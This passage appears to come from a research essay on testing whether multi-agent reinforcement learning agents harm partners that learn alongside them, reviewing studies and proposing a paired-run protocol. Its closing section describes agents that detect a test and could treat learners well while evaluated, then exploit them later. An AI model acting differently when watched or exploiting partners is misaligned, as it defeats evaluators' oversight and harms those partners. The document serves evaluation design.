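2. After 50 such steps, the outer loop adds up the mechanism's returns from all the games and changes the mechanism's policy to raise that sum. Then a new participant starts.

For two-player games, the outer loop ran 10,000 times. The researchers tried two ways of computing its changes to the mechanism. One differentiates through the participant's whole sequence of updates, which requires access to the participant's inner workings. The other tests 256 slightly altered copies of the mechanism and moves it towards those that did best, so it needs only the returns.

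They then held the trained mechanism fixed and let participants learn beside it in 12 matrix games, each with two players and two choices. They plotted the mechanism's return at each of the participant's learning steps, averaged over five runs, next to the same curve for tit-for-tat and other simple policies. The trained mechanism matched the best alternative in 11 games and clearly beat it in the prisoner's dilemma.

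These plots don't show the participant's return, so a high curve could mean that the mechanism either helped or exploited the participant. Plotting that return would take almost no extra work, because the training program already computes it at every step for the participant's gradient. The plotted curve shows how the learners fared only in the resource game, where players contribute to a common pool and the mechanism's return is defined as the participants' average welfare.

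The trial with 236 human groups used the resource game. Each group of four played ten rounds under a rule of equal shares, then ten under each of two other mechanisms. When a player dropped out, the program made random choices in their place. The researchers later discarded these choices, which made up 39% of responses, but that does not undo their effect on the remaining players, who had been learning while playing alongside them.

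Khan and colleagues came closer to measuring harm. In each grid-world game, they paired each fixed shaping agent with 100 new learners and reported both sides' returns. For comparison, they also reported returns for two kinds of ordinary pair: two beginners learning together, and a beginner learning beside an ordinary agent that had finished training and no longer changed. In the Coin Game, a learner scored 0.26 with another beginner, −0.30 with the experienced ordinary agent and −3.35 with Shaper. The learner therefore scored 3.61 points lower with Shaper than with another beginner. It would have lost 0.56 of those points with an experienced ordinary agent too, and the other 3.05 were due to Shaper in particular. These scores cover only play with the original partner still present.

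### Partners that adapt

In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) trained an agent to find the best convention its partner can follow. They tested it with three sets of partners. Partners in the first set always follow a single convention. Those in the second have learned to respond to several conventions, but not all of them. The third set is hand-written and includes a partner that copies the agent's last action only if that action is in the partner's repertoire.

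The table compares the agent with Fictitious Co-Play, which trains with a population of fixed partners. The figures are normalised returns in games where every convention has a different value.

| Game | Fixed partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching actions** | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
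| **Meeting at a landmark** | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| **Building an object with tools** | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

In the matching game, Fictitious Co-Play came out slightly ahead when tested with fixed partners but far behind when tested with adaptive ones. It had learned to go along with whatever convention its partner seemed to follow, even when the partner could have followed a better one.

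In an earlier version, from a workshop in May, Sriraman and colleagues score this directly by dividing the team's return by the highest return possible in any convention the partner can follow. In the L and R game, a partner that can follow either convention could earn 2, so an agent that settles on L with it gets a ratio of 0.5. But the partners' weights are frozen, and the paper describes each partner's policy as "fixed but potentially multi-modal", so the agent can choose among the conventions a partner already has but cannot teach it new ones.

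In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) studied mutual adaptation in a version of Overcooked where two cooks must agree on one of three recipes without talking. They first trained a group of partners to adapt to cooks with fixed habits, then froze these partners and trained the main agent with them. They tested the agent with adaptive partners from separate training runs.

Agents from five existing methods succeeded about 95% of the time with static partners, but only 35% to 56% with adaptive ones. Each cook tended to wait for the other to choose a recipe. NestRL's agent usually chose first, and it succeeded 82% of the time. The training partners mattered more than the agent's design, since the other five methods reached 68% to 92% when they also trained with adaptive partners.

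Biswas and colleagues also had 25 people play two rounds of five episodes with each of two agents, one from NestRL and one from an existing method called PACE. The teams delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. Within a round, the rate rose with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. On a workload questionnaire, participants reported less time pressure with NestRL.

That questionnaire is the closest either project comes to measuring the partner's own welfare. Both projects use a single team reward, so reporting a separate return for the partner would add no information. They measure how well the pair does together, but not how the partner later plays with others.

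### A protocol with paired runs

A test for harm through learning could combine these parts as follows:

1. Choose several learning rules, and several starting policies for each.
2. Make two identical copies of every learner. Pair one with the focal agent and the other with a baseline agent chosen in advance.
3. Run both pairings for the same number of episodes, starting from the same random seeds. Let the learners update after every episode, and let the focal agent keep its memory.
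4. Record each learner's own return in every episode.
5. Remove both agents and give the two learners the same new partners. Keep recording until the difference between their returns stops changing.
6. Use fresh copies of the learners for the next focal agent.

The focal agent's weights should stay fixed during the test if they will be fixed in use. If its developers plan to keep training it after release, it should also train during the test, since some agents shape their partners through their own updates.

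After the agents have gone, evaluators can switch learning off to see what habits the learner now has, and switch it on to see how long the learner takes to recover. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of simulated predators and prey, switched learning off and replayed its trained agents for 500 episodes, because ongoing learning distorts measures of how agents depend on each other. It also ran random predators against the same trained prey, so as not to count the prey's skill as coordination among the predators.

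To measure the learning path itself, evaluators could borrow from *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how well language-model agents learn unfamiliar games over five or ten episodes. It reports the average score, the learning gain (the average of the last few episodes minus the average of the first few), and the slope of a line fitted through all the episodes. Evaluators could compute the same numbers for a co-player, but they would need to compare them with the baseline run. In the L and R game, a learner that starts at p = 0.5 has a gain of 1.05 over six episodes with B but only 0.30 with A, which would look like healthy progress without the comparison.

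### What the L and R game would show

Suppose the focal agent is A, which always plays L, and the baseline is B, which copies the learner's previous choice. The learners follow the gradient with a step size of 0.1, and each pairing lasts six episodes.

| Learner's starting p | Total with A | Total with B | Loss from meeting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 5.90 | 5.83 | −0.07 |
| **0.3** | 5.40 | 4.57 | −0.83 |
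| **0.5** | 4.50 | 8.84 | 4.34 |
| **0.7** | 3.30 | 10.77 | 7.47 |
| **0.9** | 2.10 | 11.63 | 9.53 |

An evaluator who tried only the first two starting points would conclude that A is slightly better for learners than B. The average loss over all five is 4.09, but the separate rows are more useful because they show which learners A harms.

Next, both agents leave. The learner that started at 0.5 now always plays L if it met A, and always plays R if it met B. The value of this difference depends on the new partner.

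| New partner | Learner that met A | Learner that met B | Later loss from having met A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always plays R** | Earns 0 at first, 2 from the sixth episode | Earns 2 throughout | 6.0 in total |
| **Always plays L** | Earns 1 throughout | Earns 0 at first, 1 from the eleventh episode | −5.5 in total |
| **Another gradient learner, starting at p = 0.5** | Earns 0.5 at first, then settles at 1 | Earns 1 at first, then settles at 2 | 1 per episode, permanently |

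If half of the new partners always play R and half always play L, the later loss averages only 0.25. The evaluators should therefore choose new partners that resemble those the learner will really meet.

The last row is the most serious case. The learner that met A draws its new partner towards L, so both end up with 1 instead of 2, even though the new partner never met A. A test would miss this if it stopped when A left or if all the new partners were frozen.

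### The cost of running learners

Agapiou and colleagues trained each baseline agent in Melting Pot 2.0 for a billion steps, or about a million episodes of 1,000 steps. A test with three learning rules, five starting policies and ten repeats of each combination would need 150 learners with the focal agent and another 150 with the baseline. Evaluators can run the baseline half once and publish it, but every new focal agent still needs 150 runs. If each run were as long as Agapiou and colleagues' training, testing one focal agent in a single game would take 150 billion steps.

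Faster software helps a lot. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rewrote nine environments, mostly from Melting Pot, to run on a graphics processor. Training was at least 50 times faster than with Melting Pot's standard software, so 150 runs would take about as long as three did before. *SocialJax* also measures behaviour directly, for example by counting the river tiles agents clean or the coins of their own colour they collect. These counts would help show what a learner had learned. However, the maps differ from Melting Pot's and the agents see a grid of numbers instead of an image, so scores from the two suites are not comparable.

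Small games take even less computation. A learner with five parameters and 50 gradient steps runs in almost no time, and evaluators can often work out by hand what should happen. But a small game can have quirks that change the result. Khan and colleagues found that the current positions in the Coin Game often reveal who has just taken whose coin. An agent with no memory can therefore retaliate, which it could not do in most larger worlds.

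Evaluators can also start the learners from saved checkpoints instead of from scratch. Agapiou and colleagues already saved copies of their agents throughout training to test them at each stage. A learner that can already walk, harvest and clean might need only a short period with the focal agent to show whether its habits change. However, the test would miss the earliest stage of learning, when a partner may have the most influence, and the learner would start with habits acquired from its earlier partners.

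Partners that adapt in context need no training during the test. Weis and colleagues trained an agent to infer its opponent's strategy. With its weights frozen, the agent adapts within a single game of 100 rounds, and other laboratories could use exact copies of it. Vaid's experiments on cheating already follow much of the protocol with language models, since they compare exposed agents with a control group and then test both on a new problem. A test with partners that adapt only in context cannot detect harm that lasts only because training has changed the weights.

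### Noise and the choice of learning rule

Learning adds randomness, because a lucky early episode can lead two identical learners to behave differently. Identical seeds help at first, but once the learners' behaviour differs, they no longer meet the same chance events. Evaluators therefore need repeated runs of both the learners and the focal agent's own training. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) warns that with a single training run, a method's behaviour cannot be told apart from the outcome of that run. Even with no learning during evaluation, it used 6,000 episodes for each combination of method and partner type, in which ten separately trained agents each played 15 partners twice on each of 20 fixed seeds.

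The number of runs needed depends on the size of the harm. In Khan and colleagues' Coin Game, the learner's score had a standard deviation of 0.67 with Shaper and 0.30 with another beginner. With five runs of each, the average difference of 3.61 would have a standard error of about 0.33, so the loss would be easy to detect. A loss of 0.2 would need more than 50 runs of each to reach two standard errors. Vaid estimated the sample size before each experiment by simulating it with rates from earlier experiments, and in most cases settled on 84 agents per condition. He also wrote down the main measure and the predicted range of results in advance, which prevents evaluators from picking the learner or cut-off that shows the largest loss.

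More runs do not help if the learning rule is unlike that of the partners the agent will meet. Suppose a Q-learner in the L and R game starts by preferring L and tries R in 1% of rounds. It stays with L whether it plays with A or B. B answers a single R with another L, so trying R earns the learner nothing. For this learner, A is no worse than B, but a gradient learner that starts at 0.5 loses heavily with A.

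Loftin and Oliehoek, cited by Biswas and colleagues, showed that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with all adaptive partners in repeated coordination games. A test must therefore restrict the learners it uses, and even then an agent may score low with one of them because the task is impossible. The best remedy is probably to report results for each learning rule separately, alongside the baseline agent's, although this means giving up a single number for ranking agents. Nobody knows the learning rule of human partners, so there is no good substitute for trials with people, which bring back the problem of players who leave.

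### Keeping results comparable

Leibo and colleagues created Melting Pot partly because researchers lacked like-for-like comparisons between training methods. When partners learn, two focal agents can start with the same partners, but those partners will differ after the first update. These differences are part of what the test measures. Another laboratory can still repeat the whole test if the evaluators publish the partners' starting weights, the learning code and the seeds.

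The partner populations in current benchmarks could supply many of the starting policies. Teiletche and colleagues, for example, test their agents in a hunting game with one partner that only chases rabbits and another that only pursues stags, and in Overcooked with a partner that loads the pot but never serves. These partners are short programs with no parameters to update, so evaluators would first have to train networks to imitate them. They could then compare how well each agent scores when paired with the frozen program and how it affects a learner that starts from the same behaviour. The imitations would not be exact, and they may fail in situations that the programs handle well.

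### Agents that recognise the test

A focal agent may be able to tell whether its partner is learning. With a fixed partner, the agent in *ConventionPlay* typically tries better conventions for three to six steps before accepting the partner's, while most of the other agents settle within three. Shaper, as described earlier, changed its behaviour after its partner stopped learning. Neither did this to deceive an evaluator, but an agent with the same ability could treat learners well during a test and exploit them later. Agent E needs less skill, since it only has to count ten episodes before changing its behaviour.

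Evaluators can make this harder by mixing frozen and learning partners, varying how long pairings last, and hiding both from the agent. They can also vary when a partner stops adapting, as Sriraman and colleagues did with partners that adapt for a set number of steps and then repeat their last action. Each variation needs more runs, and an agent that waits longer than the longest pairing will still pass.

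Developers could also train an agent on the test's own learners until it harms none of them, but the agent might still harm other learners. Benchmarks already keep their test partners out of training for this reason, and a test with learning co-players would have to keep some of its learning rules secret. Other laboratories could not repeat that part of the test until the evaluators released those rules, and the evaluators would then need new ones.
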